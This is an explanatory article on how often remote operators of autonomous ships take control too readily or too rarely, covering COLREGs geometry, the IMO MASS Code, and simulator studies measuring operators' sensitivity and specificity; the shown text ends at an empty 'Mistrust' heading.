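# When remote operators of autonomous ships intervene too much or too little, and how alert design changes it

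## What a remote operator of an autonomous ship does, and the two ways to get it wrong

An autonomous ship can navigate for at least part of a voyage without a person steering. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, calls these ships maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). Sensors and software on board, together called the autonomy system, detect other traffic, plan a route and work the rudder and engines. A remote operator watches from a remote operations centre (ROC) on shore and can take control. The operator can make the mistake of taking over when the autonomy system is handling the situation, or of not taking over when it isn't.

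### One crossing

Suppose an autonomous ferry is heading north across a fjord at 12 knots. A small cargo ship, a coaster, is 1.5 nautical miles away, 35 degrees off the ferry's starboard (right-hand) bow, heading west at 9 knots. The operator on shore has the ferry's camera pictures and a chart showing both ships, with two numbers beside the coaster's symbol. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the distance at which the ships will pass if neither changes course or speed, here 0.05 nautical miles, or about 93 metres. The time until then (TCPA) is six minutes.

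Both come from one piece of geometry. Write r for the coaster's position relative to the ferry and v for its velocity relative to the ferry. Then:

TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|²

CPA = |r + v × TCPA|

With east first and north second, r is (0.86, 1.23) miles and v is (−9, −12) knots. TCPA is 22.5/225 of an hour, or six minutes. By then the coaster is 0.05 miles from the ferry, just ahead of it.

The COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, determine which vessel must give way. When two power-driven vessels in sight of each other are crossing and risk colliding, Rule 15 requires the one with the other on its starboard side to keep clear and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. Under Rule 16, this give-way vessel should act early and substantially. Rule 17 requires the other, the stand-on vessel, to keep its course and speed. It may manoeuvre once the give-way vessel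 is plainly not taking the required action, and must do so once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

So the ferry gives way. Suppose its autonomy system has planned a 40-degree turn to starboard in two minutes, when the ships will be a mile apart, to pass about 0.46 miles behind the coaster. Until then the ferry holds its course and speed, and the CPA on the operator's screen stays at 93 metres because the calculation assumes that neither ship turns. If a software fault had dropped the coaster from the ferry's planning, no turn would be coming, but the ferry's movements, the CPA and the countdown would be the same for those two minutes. During that time, the operator could tell the two cases apart only with a display of the ferry's intended track and the traffic that the plan takes into account.

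The situation would be harder to judge if the coaster came from port instead. The ferry would then be the stand-on vessel, and the rules would require it to hold its course, so it would do the same thing whether it was correctly standing on or had detected nothing.

### From watching to steering

A remote operator can intervene without steering the ship by hand. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) uses four operator control modes from the autonomous ship vocabulary of ISO, the international standards body: monitoring, strategic control, tactical control and direct control. On the ferry, monitoring means watching the picture and the plan. Strategic control would mean changing the voyage itself, such as by choosing a different berth. Tactical control would mean ordering the software to slow down or steer a given course. In direct control, the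 operator works the rudder and thrust. The line between strategic and tactical control is not sharp, but either the operator or the automation must be in control at any given moment, never both.

Control can pass to the operator in two ways. In a takeover, the operator takes control without being asked, for example because they are uneasy about a distance of 93 metres. In a handover, the ship's software requests that the operator take control. An operator who takes over has already been following the situation, but one who receives a handover request may have been busy with something else.

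Rødseth and Wennersberg set a condition for handovers that compares two times. The first is the longest time an operator needs to understand the situation and control the ship safely. The second is the shortest time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. The second must be longer. If the ferry's software can reliably predict two minutes ahead and the operator needs one, the arrangement works. If it can predict only thirty seconds ahead, somebody has to watch continuously.

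How long an operator needs is poorly known. Rødseth and Wennersberg think an operator in a centre very likely needs less than a minute, but they say this is their opinion, and they base it partly on a car-driving experiment in which seven seconds seemed to be enough. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from vessels that points to longer times than in the car experiment. First experiments on highly automated inland vessels suggest more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. Survey answers about conventional merchant ships run to minutes, though these include the walk to the controls. The seven-second figure is probably optimistic for a ferry.

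Researchers also disagree about whether the operator should be watching at all. Rødseth and Wennersberg advise against having one person watch one ship on which mostly nothing happens. They think the automation should alert the operator when attention is needed. This depends on the automation detecting the problem. Christensen and colleagues point out that conventional systems handle obstacles and geometry but do not interpret a flag that marks divers in the water, or a vessel on fire. If the ship does not detect the danger, it sends no alert, and an operator who waits for alerts has little chance of taking over unasked. The choice between continuous watching and waiting for alerts therefore already makes one error or the other more likely.

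The job requires a seafarer's knowledge in either case. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency that identified operators' tasks and skills for a feeder ship, a car and passenger ferry and a bulk carrier. The study's list of skills starts from the international standards for training and certifying seafarers.

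### The conditions a ship may sail in

An operator judging the ferry's plan also needs to know whether the ferry is in conditions it was designed for. IMO's *MASS Code*, the international safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships, uses the term "operational envelope" for a ship's capabilities and limitations: the area it works in, the traffic, the weather, the quality of the data link, and the division of tasks between people and software. An envelope can include situations in which an operator has to be in control, although people often use the phrase only for conditions a ship can handle alone. Being inside the envelope is therefore not, by itself, a reason to leave the ship alone.

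Each system on board has its own operational design domain, which is narrower than the ship's envelope. If fog blinds the ferry's cameras but radar still gives an adequate picture, the cameras are outside their domain, but the ferry is still inside its envelope, in what IMO calls a degraded state. If the ferry as a whole can no longer stay inside its envelope, it should notify the operator and enter a fallback state that its designers have defined and tested beforehand, for instance holding position. The only requirement, as Rødseth and Wennersberg note, is that the risk in this state should not be intolerable, so a ferry that stops in the middle of a busy channel may still need a person quickly.

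Christensen and colleagues built a small version of this sequence and ran it in a harbour. After an alert, a model that interprets camera images either keeps the vessel where it is or picks a cautious manoeuvre from a set of short tracks that the software has already checked for open water. The manoeuvre is meant to give the operator time during the handover, and the operator can override it at once with a joystick. One field run shows that the whole sequence works, but not how often an operator would override it needlessly.

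### Four outcomes

Set what the operator did against whether the ship needed help, and there are four possibilities.

| | The ship's own plan was not safe | The ship's own plan was safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator took control** | Intervened when needed | Intervened when not needed (over-intervention) |
| **Operator left the ship in control** | Held back wrongly (under-intervention) | Held back rightly |

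Taking control too late also counts as under-intervention. If the operator of the ferry with the software fault waits to act until the coaster fills the camera picture, the log will record an intervention, but the operator should have acted minutes earlier, when it would have been useful.

Under-intervention can lead to a collision, a grounding, or a last-minute manoeuvre with few options left. Over-intervention replaces a sound plan with the improvisation of a person who may have only part of the picture, and it takes that person's attention away from everything else. Suppose the ferry's operator takes control just when the software would have turned to starboard, and turns 20 degrees to port instead. The ferry now crosses the coaster's bow at a distance of about 0.18 miles. Under the software's plan, it would have passed behind the coaster at 0.46 miles, and passing behind is preferred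 under Rule 15. The operator's turn leaves more room than the 93 metres that caused the alarm, but makes the encounter worse than it would have been under the software's plan.

In the table, whether a decision is right depends on the ship's plan, not the outcome. Ignoring a ferry that has no plan to avoid a coaster is an error even if the coaster happens to turn away in time. Both kinds of error are therefore hard to count in service. Once the operator has turned the ferry, nobody sees what the software would have done, and many cases of under-intervention end without damage. In a simulator, an experimenter can fix in advance whether the ship's plan is safe, then work out sensitivity (the share of needed interventions that operators make) and specificity (the share of unneeded ones that they avoid).

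### Which ships sail this way today

Few ships are fully crewless or remotely operated. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes their number as limited and reports a growing number of successful trials, but gives no count and names no vessels. The best-known examples in trade are Norwegian, the container ship *Yara Birkeland* and the cargo ferries of the grocery distributor ASKO. Both companies started service with crew aboard, and IMO has not publicly confirmed that either has since removed them. Rødseth and Wennersberg described such projects in 2023 as mostly tied to defined areas in national and relatively sheltered waters. Norway has also included autonomy in a public ferry contract for the crossing between Lavik and Oppedal.

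Christensen and colleagues found in 2025 that most onshore centres had one operator for each vessel. They knew of no published demonstration, in realistic conditions, that one operator could supervise several vessels acceptably, although the industry expects to adopt that arrangement.

When a shore operator fails to intervene when needed during a trial with crew on board, someone on the bridge can still catch the mistake. A clean record from such a trial therefore reflects the work of both the operator and the crew, so readers need to know who was aboard to interpret the results. For ships under the MASS Code, the minimum safe manning document should state whether a crew member or a remote operator fills each position.

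### What the MASS Code requires about intervening

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 1 July and is non-mandatory. For now, governments can apply it, adapt it or choose not to use it. IMO plans to start work in December 2026 on a framework for gathering experience with the Code. It expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and intends it to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

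According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), the Code covers only cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, and excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft. The committee also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tonnage. The Code doesn't cover a passenger ferry like the one in the fjord, so anyone who wants to run one has to satisfy the national authority on other grounds. It is still the best available indication of what regulators want from human control.

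According to IMO, every autonomous ship should have one human master at any time, who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and equipped to intervene. The master should be on the ship if anyone else is aboard, and may otherwise work from a centre on shore. Remote operators should be able to understand the system's output, check its decisions and override it, with "ample time and sufficient information" to do so. The override should be simple, work independently of the system it overrides, and give control immediately. Only one place should be able to control the ship at a time, and both ship and centre should show clearly where it is being controlled from.

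Nearly all of this concerns whether a person *can* intervene. The Code addresses when a person *should* intervene only through phrases such as "if required" and "when necessary", which it does not define. It includes a provision that operators be able to take over in a time frame that minimises risk and disruption, which implies that a takeover can be disruptive. The Code leaves the rest to the concept of operations, the document in which the applicant for approval describes how the ship will work, including how people will monitor it and intervene. An applicant could meet every provision on override and still give the operator watching the coaster no guidance on whether 93 metres and six minutes is a reason to act.

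## Measuring both errors in a simulator

To count an operator's errors, researchers must first decide which interventions were needed. The COLREGs settle this only partly. As Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) note in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, the rules deliberately leave terms such as "safe speed", "ample time" and "good seamanship" open so that they fit many situations. Researchers have translated parts of the rules into formal logic, or into penalty scores for encounters with a single ship, but nobody has a dependable way to turn the vague terms into pass-fail thresholds. Simulator tests therefore rely on experts to judge which interventions were needed.

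### Deciding whether an intervention was needed

Norwegian researchers have proposed a procedure in which several experts study each scenario independently. The experts get all the relevant information and can replay the encounter. Each then decides whether an operator should intervene in the ship's plan. If they agree, their answer becomes the scoring key; otherwise, the scenario is left out of the test.

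The experts also need to set a deadline, because taking control too late counts as under-intervention. They can use geometry to help set it. In the example of the ferry whose faulty software had dropped the coaster, the operator could make the 40-degree starboard turn that working software would have made. Turning after two minutes takes the ferry past the coaster at 0.46 miles, after three minutes at 0.35, after four at 0.25, and after five at 0.15. If the experts want at least 0.3 miles, the operator has about three and a half minutes to turn. These figures treat the turn as instantaneous, so the deadline for a real ship would be earlier.

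Dropping the disputed scenarios gives a clean answer key, but it removes the encounters that depend most on judgement. Suppose a share q of competent navigators would intervene in a scenario, and three of them assess it independently. The chance that all three agree is q³ + (1 − q)³. If 95% of navigators would intervene, the scenario has an 86% chance of staying in the test. At 70% the chance is 37%, and for an even split it is 25%. Because the test loses most of its ambiguous scenarios, a good score is weak evidence about how an operator handles ambiguity. When an evenly split scenario does stay in, chance has decided which answer counts as correct, and an operator can lose a mark for a defensible decision.

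An experimenter could keep the scenarios that experts disagree on and report them separately, without marking either choice as correct. If two of three experts would intervene but only one operator in ten intervenes, the person approving the operation should know that, even if no individual operator clearly made a mistake.

Hindsight is another problem, because an expert who replays an encounter knows how the other ships moved, while the operator had perhaps a minute and one screen. It would help to ask the experts whether the ship's plan was safe, and whether someone with the operator's display could have known this before the deadline. A "no" to both suggests a fault in the display rather than the operator. Expert judgement is also uneven. *Towards Automated Performance Assessment for Maritime Navigation* describes the assessment of trainees in simulators as still largely subjective, and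 cites research suggesting that such assessments have limited reliability.

### Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy

With an answer key and a deadline, every run falls into one of the four outcomes set out earlier. In the usual statistical terms, a needed intervention made in time is a true positive (TP), under-intervention is a false negative (FN), over-intervention is a false positive (FP), and rightly holding back is a true negative (TN). Three measures follow from the counts:

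Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

The rate of under-intervention is one minus sensitivity, and the rate of over-intervention is one minus specificity. An operator who takes control immediately in every scenario needs no judgement to achieve a sensitivity of 1, because there are no false negatives, but has a specificity of 0, because there are no true negatives. An operator who never takes control has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. A claim that operators "caught every dangerous situation" therefore means little without the number of safe situations in which they also took over.

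### Seven officers in Storfjorden

*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) describes the clearest attempt to measure both errors on ships, made in a bridge simulator in Norway. The seven participants were senior-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea. The researchers told them they were in a remote operations centre, in charge of eight ships, too many to follow in detail. When a ship raised a red flag, the participant went to its simulated bridge, which had radar, an outside view and two electronic charts, one of which showed the software's proposed route.

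The software was a mock-up. An experienced navigator had drawn the proposed routes beforehand, so every participant judged the same plan. The autopilot followed these routes unless the participant intervened.

The eight scenarios came from a record of 1,010 ferry crossings in Storfjorden, a fjord in north-western Norway. The fjord is three to four nautical miles wide where the encounters took place. The participants supervised an 80-metre container ship among coastal ferries and other traffic. All eight were challenging scenarios, and in several of the original encounters a ship had departed from the COLREGs. Three experts independently assessed the proposed manoeuvres.

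Participants had one to two minutes between the notice and the start of the manoeuvre. The researchers chose this window as a compromise. An earlier notice would give people more time, but it would also produce more false alarms and misses because software predicts traffic less accurately further ahead.

Half of the proposals were poor, but according to Madsen and colleagues, none of the four would have caused a collision. Participants should preferably have chosen one of the better solutions available. The experiment therefore tested whether people recognise an inferior plan. It didn't measure how often they would miss a plan that leads to a collision, which might be easier to spot.

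Seven participants each completed eight scenarios, for a total of 56 runs, half of which needed an intervention. The number of needless interventions happened to equal the number of missed ones, so sensitivity, specificity and accuracy were identical. Not counting any late interventions, participants intervened 28 times, as often as the experts thought necessary, but partly in the wrong scenarios. One scenario alone produced five needless interventions, so there were also at least five misses, and all three measures were at most 23 out of 28, or 82%.

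The participants behaved very differently. One took control in seven of the eight scenarios, catching all four poor proposals but also overriding three of the four good ones (sensitivity 1, specificity 0.25, accuracy 0.63). Another intervened only twice and so missed at least two of the four poor proposals. The participant with the highest accuracy did well on both kinds of scenario. A group average would not describe any of these people, and a centre that employed the first two would have too much intervention on one's watch and too little on the other's.

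The differences between scenarios were just as large. In one, every participant correctly intervened. Participants also did well in simple encounters, where it is obvious why a ship turns to starboard for a single crossing ship. Accuracy was lowest, at 0.29, in a scenario where five of the seven participants took control although the experts saw no need. In that encounter, a ferry gave way to a larger cruise ship even though the COLREGs made the ferry the stand-on vessel, so anyone who used the rules to predict the ferry's movements would have been wrong. The 0.29 figure is rough because there were only seven participants. A 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would get this scenario right runs from about 4% to 71%.

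Two of those five needless interventions led to close-quarters situations, in which ships come uncomfortably close to each other. In interviews afterwards, neither of the two participants had noticed, and both thought they had understood the traffic and acted adequately. This is worrying because an operator who doesn't know that a takeover made things worse won't report it or learn from it.

### What the officers said afterwards

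The researchers asked participants how easily they could understand how the system arrived at its suggestions. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the answers ranged from 21% to 78%, with a mean of 59%. People who reported a better understanding were not noticeably more accurate, nor did they intervene noticeably more or less often. If the participants are numbered the same way in both sets of results, the one who intervened seven times rated their understanding at 74%, and the one who intervened twice rated theirs at 72%. Two of the seven participants said that none of the suggestions had been misleading.

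With seven people, only a correlation of about 0.75 or more could be distinguished from chance, so a moderate one may exist. Still, an approval body has no grounds here for replacing a test with an operator's statement that they understand the software.

Several participants who intervened needlessly said they did so because they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as quickly as possible. The quickest intervention came 15 seconds after the notice. The researchers suspect that mistrust of the system led to some of the fast interventions and that participants who rarely intervened relied on it too much, but the experiment didn't test either explanation.

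Participants also tended to take control when they could not explain a proposal. Five of the seven said the system's reasoning was much harder to follow when it took more than one ship into account. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard, and participants thought the system would turn to port and pass ahead of both. The planned route actually passed behind the nearer ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the other.

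These reasons matter for scoring because starting the proposed turn a minute early and turning the other way both count as false positives, though the risks are quite different. A test should record the decision to take control, the manoeuvre, and how close the ships then came.

The participants were familiar with simulators but new to this system, so practice might change the results. The researchers consider user tests useful but not sufficient for approval.

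### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose an operator faces 20 independent runs in which an intervention is needed and misses none. If the true miss rate is p, a clean record over n runs has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with that record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 runs, p is 0.139. An operator who misses about 14% of dangerous situations would still complete all 20 runs without a miss one time in twenty. Solving for n gives the number of runs needed to support a claim, such as 59 runs without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 5%.

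| Miss rate to be ruled out | Runs needed with no misses | Runs needed if one miss is allowed | Chance that an operator who misses 1% completes the no-miss test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 22 | 87% |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 75% |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 55% |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 5% |

As the last column shows, a strict pass mark can fail a good operator. An operator who misses one dangerous situation in a hundred is well inside a 5% limit, yet has a 45% chance of failing the 59-run test, which allows no misses. Allowing one miss in 93 runs gives the regulator the same assurance and raises that operator's chance of passing from 55% to 76%. The test designer has to choose the rule beforehand, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if a candidate who misses once in 59 runs is given more runs until they pass.

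Only runs in which an intervention is needed count towards these totals. Measuring over-intervention requires separate safe runs and a separate limit, which can be looser if a needless takeover does less harm than a miss. Fourteen safe runs without a needless takeover would rule out a rate of 20% or more. Only 28 of the 56 runs in Storfjorden count towards the miss rate, so even if operators had missed none, a rate of about 10% would still have been possible, assuming all 28 runs were independent.

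### Why repeated runs count for less

The runs were not independent, although the formula assumes they were. Each person brings the same habits to every run, and each scenario has the same difficulty for everyone. The participant who took control seven times was likely to do so in an eighth scenario, and the scenario that drew five needless interventions would probably have misled many of the next seven people too.

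How much this matters depends on what the test is meant to prove. If an authority wants to license one operator, 59 runs by that person can be enough, provided each run uses a different scenario drawn from the traffic the person will face. Fifty-nine runs of the same scenario would show only that the operator can handle that scenario, and after the first few runs the results would reflect the operator's memory of it.

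If the authority wants to approve a centre whose staff will change, the test has to represent operators in general, and 59 runs by one person are close to a sample of one. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect. When each person does m runs, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs by the same person, the effective number of runs is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If five people do four runs each and the correlation between runs by the same person is 0.3, the 20 runs give about as much information as 10.5 independent runs. If each person either always misses or never does, the correlation is 1 and the test has only five independent observations. Even if none of the five missed, as many as 45% of operators could be people who always miss.

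The same reasoning applies to scenarios. Storfjorden had four that needed an intervention. Even if nobody had missed any of them, operators could still miss up to 53% of comparable scenarios. Only adding scenarios would lower that figure, even with a hundred more participants. A designer with a fixed budget therefore usually learns more from many people doing a few varied runs each than from a few people doing many.

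### A test sea and a real one

In Storfjorden half of the scenarios needed an intervention. This is an efficient way to observe both errors, but most of a voyage is much quieter, and one consequence is that accuracy in the test can't be carried over to service. If b is the base rate, the share of encounters in which an intervention is needed, then:

Accuracy = b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × specificity

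Imagine two operators. Anna has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, while Bjørn has 0.60 and 0.95. In a test with equal halves both have an accuracy of 77.5%. Now give each of them 2,000 encounters at sea, of which 20 need an intervention. Anna misses one and takes control needlessly 792 times. Bjørn misses eight and takes control needlessly 99 times. Bjørn's accuracy is now 95% and Anna's 60%, although Bjørn has left eight times as many dangerous encounters alone. Whether his record is better depends on what each error costs, and the accuracy figure can't settle that. (The base rate also determines how many of a ship's alerts are false, which belongs with the setting of alert thresholds.)

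Sensitivity and specificity don't depend arithmetically on the mix of scenarios, but operators may behave differently when the mix changes. Participants who discover that half the proposals are poor have good reason to suspect the next one, while the same people may approve a plan at a glance after three weeks without a bad one. A balanced test could therefore overstate sensitivity and understate specificity compared with real service. The Storfjorden participants were also called to the bridge for every encounter, so the test didn't measure whether they would have noticed one without a call.

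Copying the real mix would take a lot of simulator time. If one encounter in 100 needs intervention, getting 59 that do would take 5,900 encounters, or nearly 500 hours at five minutes each. A workable compromise is to estimate both rates in a balanced test, then give some operators long, ordinary watches with one or two poor plans hidden in them. If they miss a much larger share of poor plans in the long watches, the balanced test's miss rate was too low.

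### Tests since then

Nobody appears to have repeated the Storfjorden design yet with enough people and scenarios to support an approval, but other experiments improve on parts of it.

Larger groups are feasible. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* reports an experiment with 32 participants, randomly assigned to combinations of five factors, including whether they watched one ship or three and whether they monitored for 5 minutes or 30 before anything happened. Each participant completed one handover and then one takeover, so no one person's habits could affect more than one takeover result. But both tasks contained a real critical event, so the experiment can show late or missed interventions but has no safe runs in which to count needless ones. The doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* includes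 a controlled experiment with 34 navigators that tested how showing more of a collision-avoidance system's workings affects the people supervising it.

Some of the Storfjorden researchers later tested richer displays. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) gave students and licensed navigators labels, diagrams and simulations of the software's planned actions. Participants preferred the displays that helped them see how the situation would develop, but their awareness of the situation did not improve consistently, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decisions. These results are a good reason to measure both errors whenever a display changes, because an explanation that stops operators from overriding good plans could also make them accept bad ones. Counting only needless takeovers would show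 the first effect but miss the second.

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) studied explanations for avoidance manoeuvres with only four participants, all experienced mariners. It was an early trial meant to collect opinions, and it can't provide error rates. Its simulated software had the exact position of every other vessel, so the trial couldn't reproduce the fault in the ferry example, where a ship drops out of the planning.

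*A Remote Operator's Ship Collision Avoidance Performance Evaluation Model* (2025) uses a collision-avoidance system instead of a panel of experts. It compares a trainee's decisions in each time interval with the system's decisions in an equivalent situation. This is more consistent than an instructor's impression and shows when the two diverge. It has a serious flaw as an approval test, because it treats the software as the standard even when the operator differs from it by correctly overriding a bad plan. The method could work if the reference system were independent of the one on the ship and had been checked separately.

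Two Japanese projects study how one person monitors several ships at once, which the industry expects to become the working arrangement. 前畑, 鈴木 and colleagues (2026), in *遠隔操船における複数隻監視の基礎的研究* (a basic study of monitoring several vessels in remote ship handling), used a ship-handling simulator to examine navigators' decisions. In the experiment described in Murai's *Multi-vessel Monitoring* (2026), a captain watches four vessels through replayed data from real navigation while sensors record eye movements and heart activity. Replayed traffic is realistic but can't react if the captain changes course, so it is better suited to studying attention than the effects of an intervention.

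The most useful idea comes from a study of land robots, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). Every participant watched the same pre-recorded run of a tracked robot, with failures built in at known points, and could intervene once. The researchers recorded when each person intervened and where they sent the robot, then simulated the rest of the run to see how effective the intervention was. A ship simulator could continue each encounter twice, once with the operator's manoeuvre and once with the ship's own plan. Comparing the two would show how much closer or further apart the ships passed because of the intervention. This comparison is normally impossible at sea because the ship's own plan is not carried out once someone takes control. The test would have identified the two close-quarters situations in Storfjorden without relying on the participants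 to notice them.

### Designing a test for approval

An authority approving an operation should first state the claim it will test, for instance that operators at the centre miss fewer than 5% of needed interventions and take control needlessly in fewer than 20% of safe encounters. It should then calculate how many simulator runs are needed to test each limit, and increase that number to allow for using the same operators and scenarios more than once.

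The scenarios should come from recorded traffic in the waters where the ship will sail, and they need to include failures. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends certifying remote operators on demonstrated competence rather than completed courses, with simulator exercises that cover degraded sensors, delayed communications, several vessels and emergency handovers. Good performance with perfect radar and an instant data link is little evidence of how an operator will perform on a foggy night with a two-second delay.

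Automated testing of the autonomy system can supply some of the hard cases. Vasanthan and colleagues describe a framework in which a program generates encounters, evaluates how the navigation software handles them, and uses the results to search for ones it handles badly. Operators could then face the software's worst plans in the simulator. Because the search deliberately collects failures, the designer should report results for these cases separately from those for ordinary traffic, since a combined miss rate would not describe either one.

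Simulator tests will not cover the rarest situations. Vasanthan and colleagues distinguish encounters that a ship is likely to meet within months from those that might occur once in a hundred years, and testing has to stop somewhere in between, at a level of remaining risk that someone accepts. They also point out that the usual standard for novel designs, that they be at least as safe as conventional ones, is difficult to apply. How well human navigators do now is hard to establish, so there is no agreed figure to match. A simulator could supply part of that figure if ordinary bridge crews sailed the same encounters. The comparison would be less exact than one between remote operators, because crews who steer for themselves soon create different traffic situations from the same start.

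A pass can also become outdated, because software updates can change how a ship behaves in ways that are hard to predict. Operators who learned when to distrust the old version may be wrong about the new one. Vasanthan and colleagues note that current rules don't explicitly require new software tests after each update. The approval should therefore name the software version and display used in the test, and specify which changes require operators to retake it.

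## Why operators take control when the risk is low

Operators may take control needlessly because they have local knowledge that the autonomy system may lack. Someone who has worked in a fjord for years knows its traffic and the habits of the people on the water, and so notices dangers or better manoeuvres that the system misses. If operators can act on this only by taking full control, they will do so even when the concern is small. On this account, operators with good judgement over-intervene because they have no smaller way to intervene, so telling them to trust the ship more won't help.

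Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022) proposed the core of this argument in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, after interviewing maritime practitioners in Sweden. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how many needless takeovers it explains, and operators also take control for other reasons.

### Eight practitioners and ten scenarios

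The interviews were part of a project on what people on shore can contribute to the safety of autonomous ships. According to the University of York's project summary, *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)*, these ships leave their planned route when they detect a hazard, but they can also leave it because of wrong information or a fault. When that happens, someone on shore has to notice in time.

Asplund and Ulfvengren define the operator's job as handling what the ship's designers failed to foresee. They reason that if a ship cannot even bring itself to a safe state, its engineers must have overlooked the hazard or misunderstood its implications, so the operator who steps in is dealing with an "unknown unknown". This definition covers only necessary interventions. Operators still spend most of each watch looking at ordinary traffic, and each time they have to decide whether the situation is one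 the designers did not foresee.

The eight participants came from two government agencies. The Swedish Maritime Administration runs pilotage and vessel traffic services (VTS), which monitor ship traffic in an area and inform or advise ships. The Swedish Transport Administration operates road ferries and had ordered some that should eventually sail autonomously. In three-hour sessions, the participants each worked through three to five scenarios drawn at random from ten. They used a professional traffic-monitoring system with a sea chart, and could open a simulated ship's camera picture, radar and health status. The researchers asked them to think aloud and questioned them as they worked.

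In some scenarios, equipment failed, for example the engine, then the radio system ships use to broadcast their position (AIS), then the radar. In others, the ship's route crossed a restricted area that only the ship or only the centre knew about. The ship also met other vessels, from a supertanker to a group of kayaks, and either changed its route or carried on. In the busiest scenario, a change in the weather made several autonomous ships reroute at once, while one ship in danger of running aground did not reroute.

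Experience helped the participants imagine how a situation might develop. One participant dismissed an alert about the kayaks, reasoning that the ship's camera and radar should pick them up easily. When the interviewer asked whether there was really no need to worry, the participant suggested that the kayakers might lose their nerve after the ship had altered course, and turn back or split up. The participant therefore wanted to keep an eye on them to "help the system a bit".

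Experience also led some participants to overlook problems. Several said that ships meet all the time and that an autonomous ship has to manage this alone, and then did not investigate a clear warning. One removed a warning without realising that parts of the ship had broken down. This participant had noticed that the new route ended somewhere other than the original destination, but explained it away. Asplund and Ulfvengren attribute such cases either to too little knowledge of the system or to very firm ideas about how to interpret a situation at sea.

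The researchers conclude that operators might be better than designers at identifying risk, and that this might prompt operators to take control when the risk is quite low. Their example, the kayak conversation, supports only the claim about identifying risk, because the participant thought of a danger that the ship had perhaps not accounted for but did not take control or ask to. The published excerpts show more neglected warnings than hasty takeovers.

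Asplund and Ulfvengren's trials could not have settled the matter because they did not count interventions. They studied how people interpret a ship's behaviour before any takeover and paid little attention to how the scenarios ended. They also kept the sessions unhurried, which encourages careful reasoning. An operator who has six minutes before a coaster crosses the bow may act more on impulse. Neither author appears to have published a follow-up that counts takeovers, so the small Storfjorden test remains the best source of that count for ships.

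### From local knowledge to full control

The participants had local knowledge. VTS operators described telling crews which ships they would meet and on which side of an island each would pass. One mentioned an internal guideline to keep ships from meeting at a particular point, especially in fog. But an operator who follows one ship along a coast, or several ships in different countries, has to monitor waters they know only from the chart. Asplund and Ulfvengren suggest marking "critical areas" and their hazards for such operators. Designers could also program some of this knowledge into the ship, although it would be easier to enter the places where ships should not meet than to model how nervous kayakers behave.

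Local knowledge can also prevent needless takeovers. In the Storfjorden scenario that misled most participants, a ferry unexpectedly gave way to a cruise ship. If ferries there often do this, an operator who knew the fjord might have expected it and left the ship's plan alone.

An operator can imagine dangers that are unlikely to occur. Suppose an operator thinks of five things that could go wrong in an encounter, each independent and with a 1% probability. The chance that at least one happens is just under 5%. Even if the ship could cope with none of them, an operator who took control whenever such concerns came to mind would do so needlessly about 19 times out of 20. A more knowledgeable operator can think of more things that could go wrong, and so may see more reasons to take over even when the danger is no greater. Taking control just to make a better manoeuvre also counts as over-intervention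 if the ship's own plan was safe enough.

The design of the ship and the centre determines whether operators can intervene without taking full control. When a ship in one scenario approached an area with divers, a participant wanted to slow it down and contact whoever was responsible for the decision. The participant also thought a traffic operator should be able to drop the anchor if there was no time to call anyone. VTS operators are also used to solving problems by radio, such as by persuading one of two ships to change speed.

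A smaller intervention of this kind would work well in the ferry and coaster example. If the operator halved the ferry's speed at once, from 12 knots to 6, it would pass about 0.55 miles behind the coaster, assuming the speed changed instantly, compared with 0.46 miles under the software's planned turn. The ferry would lose about four minutes, and the software could keep steering. However, slowing down is not always harmless. If the coaster came from port, Rule 17 would require the ferry to keep its speed.

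An operator also cannot use a speed order to tell the ship that one of the kayaks is turning back. The BOAUT researchers therefore propose letting operators pass on such cues while the ship stays in control. If a ship had only the simple, immediate override that the MASS Code calls for, its operator would have to choose between taking control and leaving the ship alone, as the argument describes.

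The clearest case of operators using full control for a small purpose comes from Storfjorden, where several participants took over to carry out the manoeuvre as quickly as possible, rather than to act on superior local knowledge. They had no button for approving the plan and starting it early, which shows that a missing tool can lead to needless takeovers.

### Mistrust

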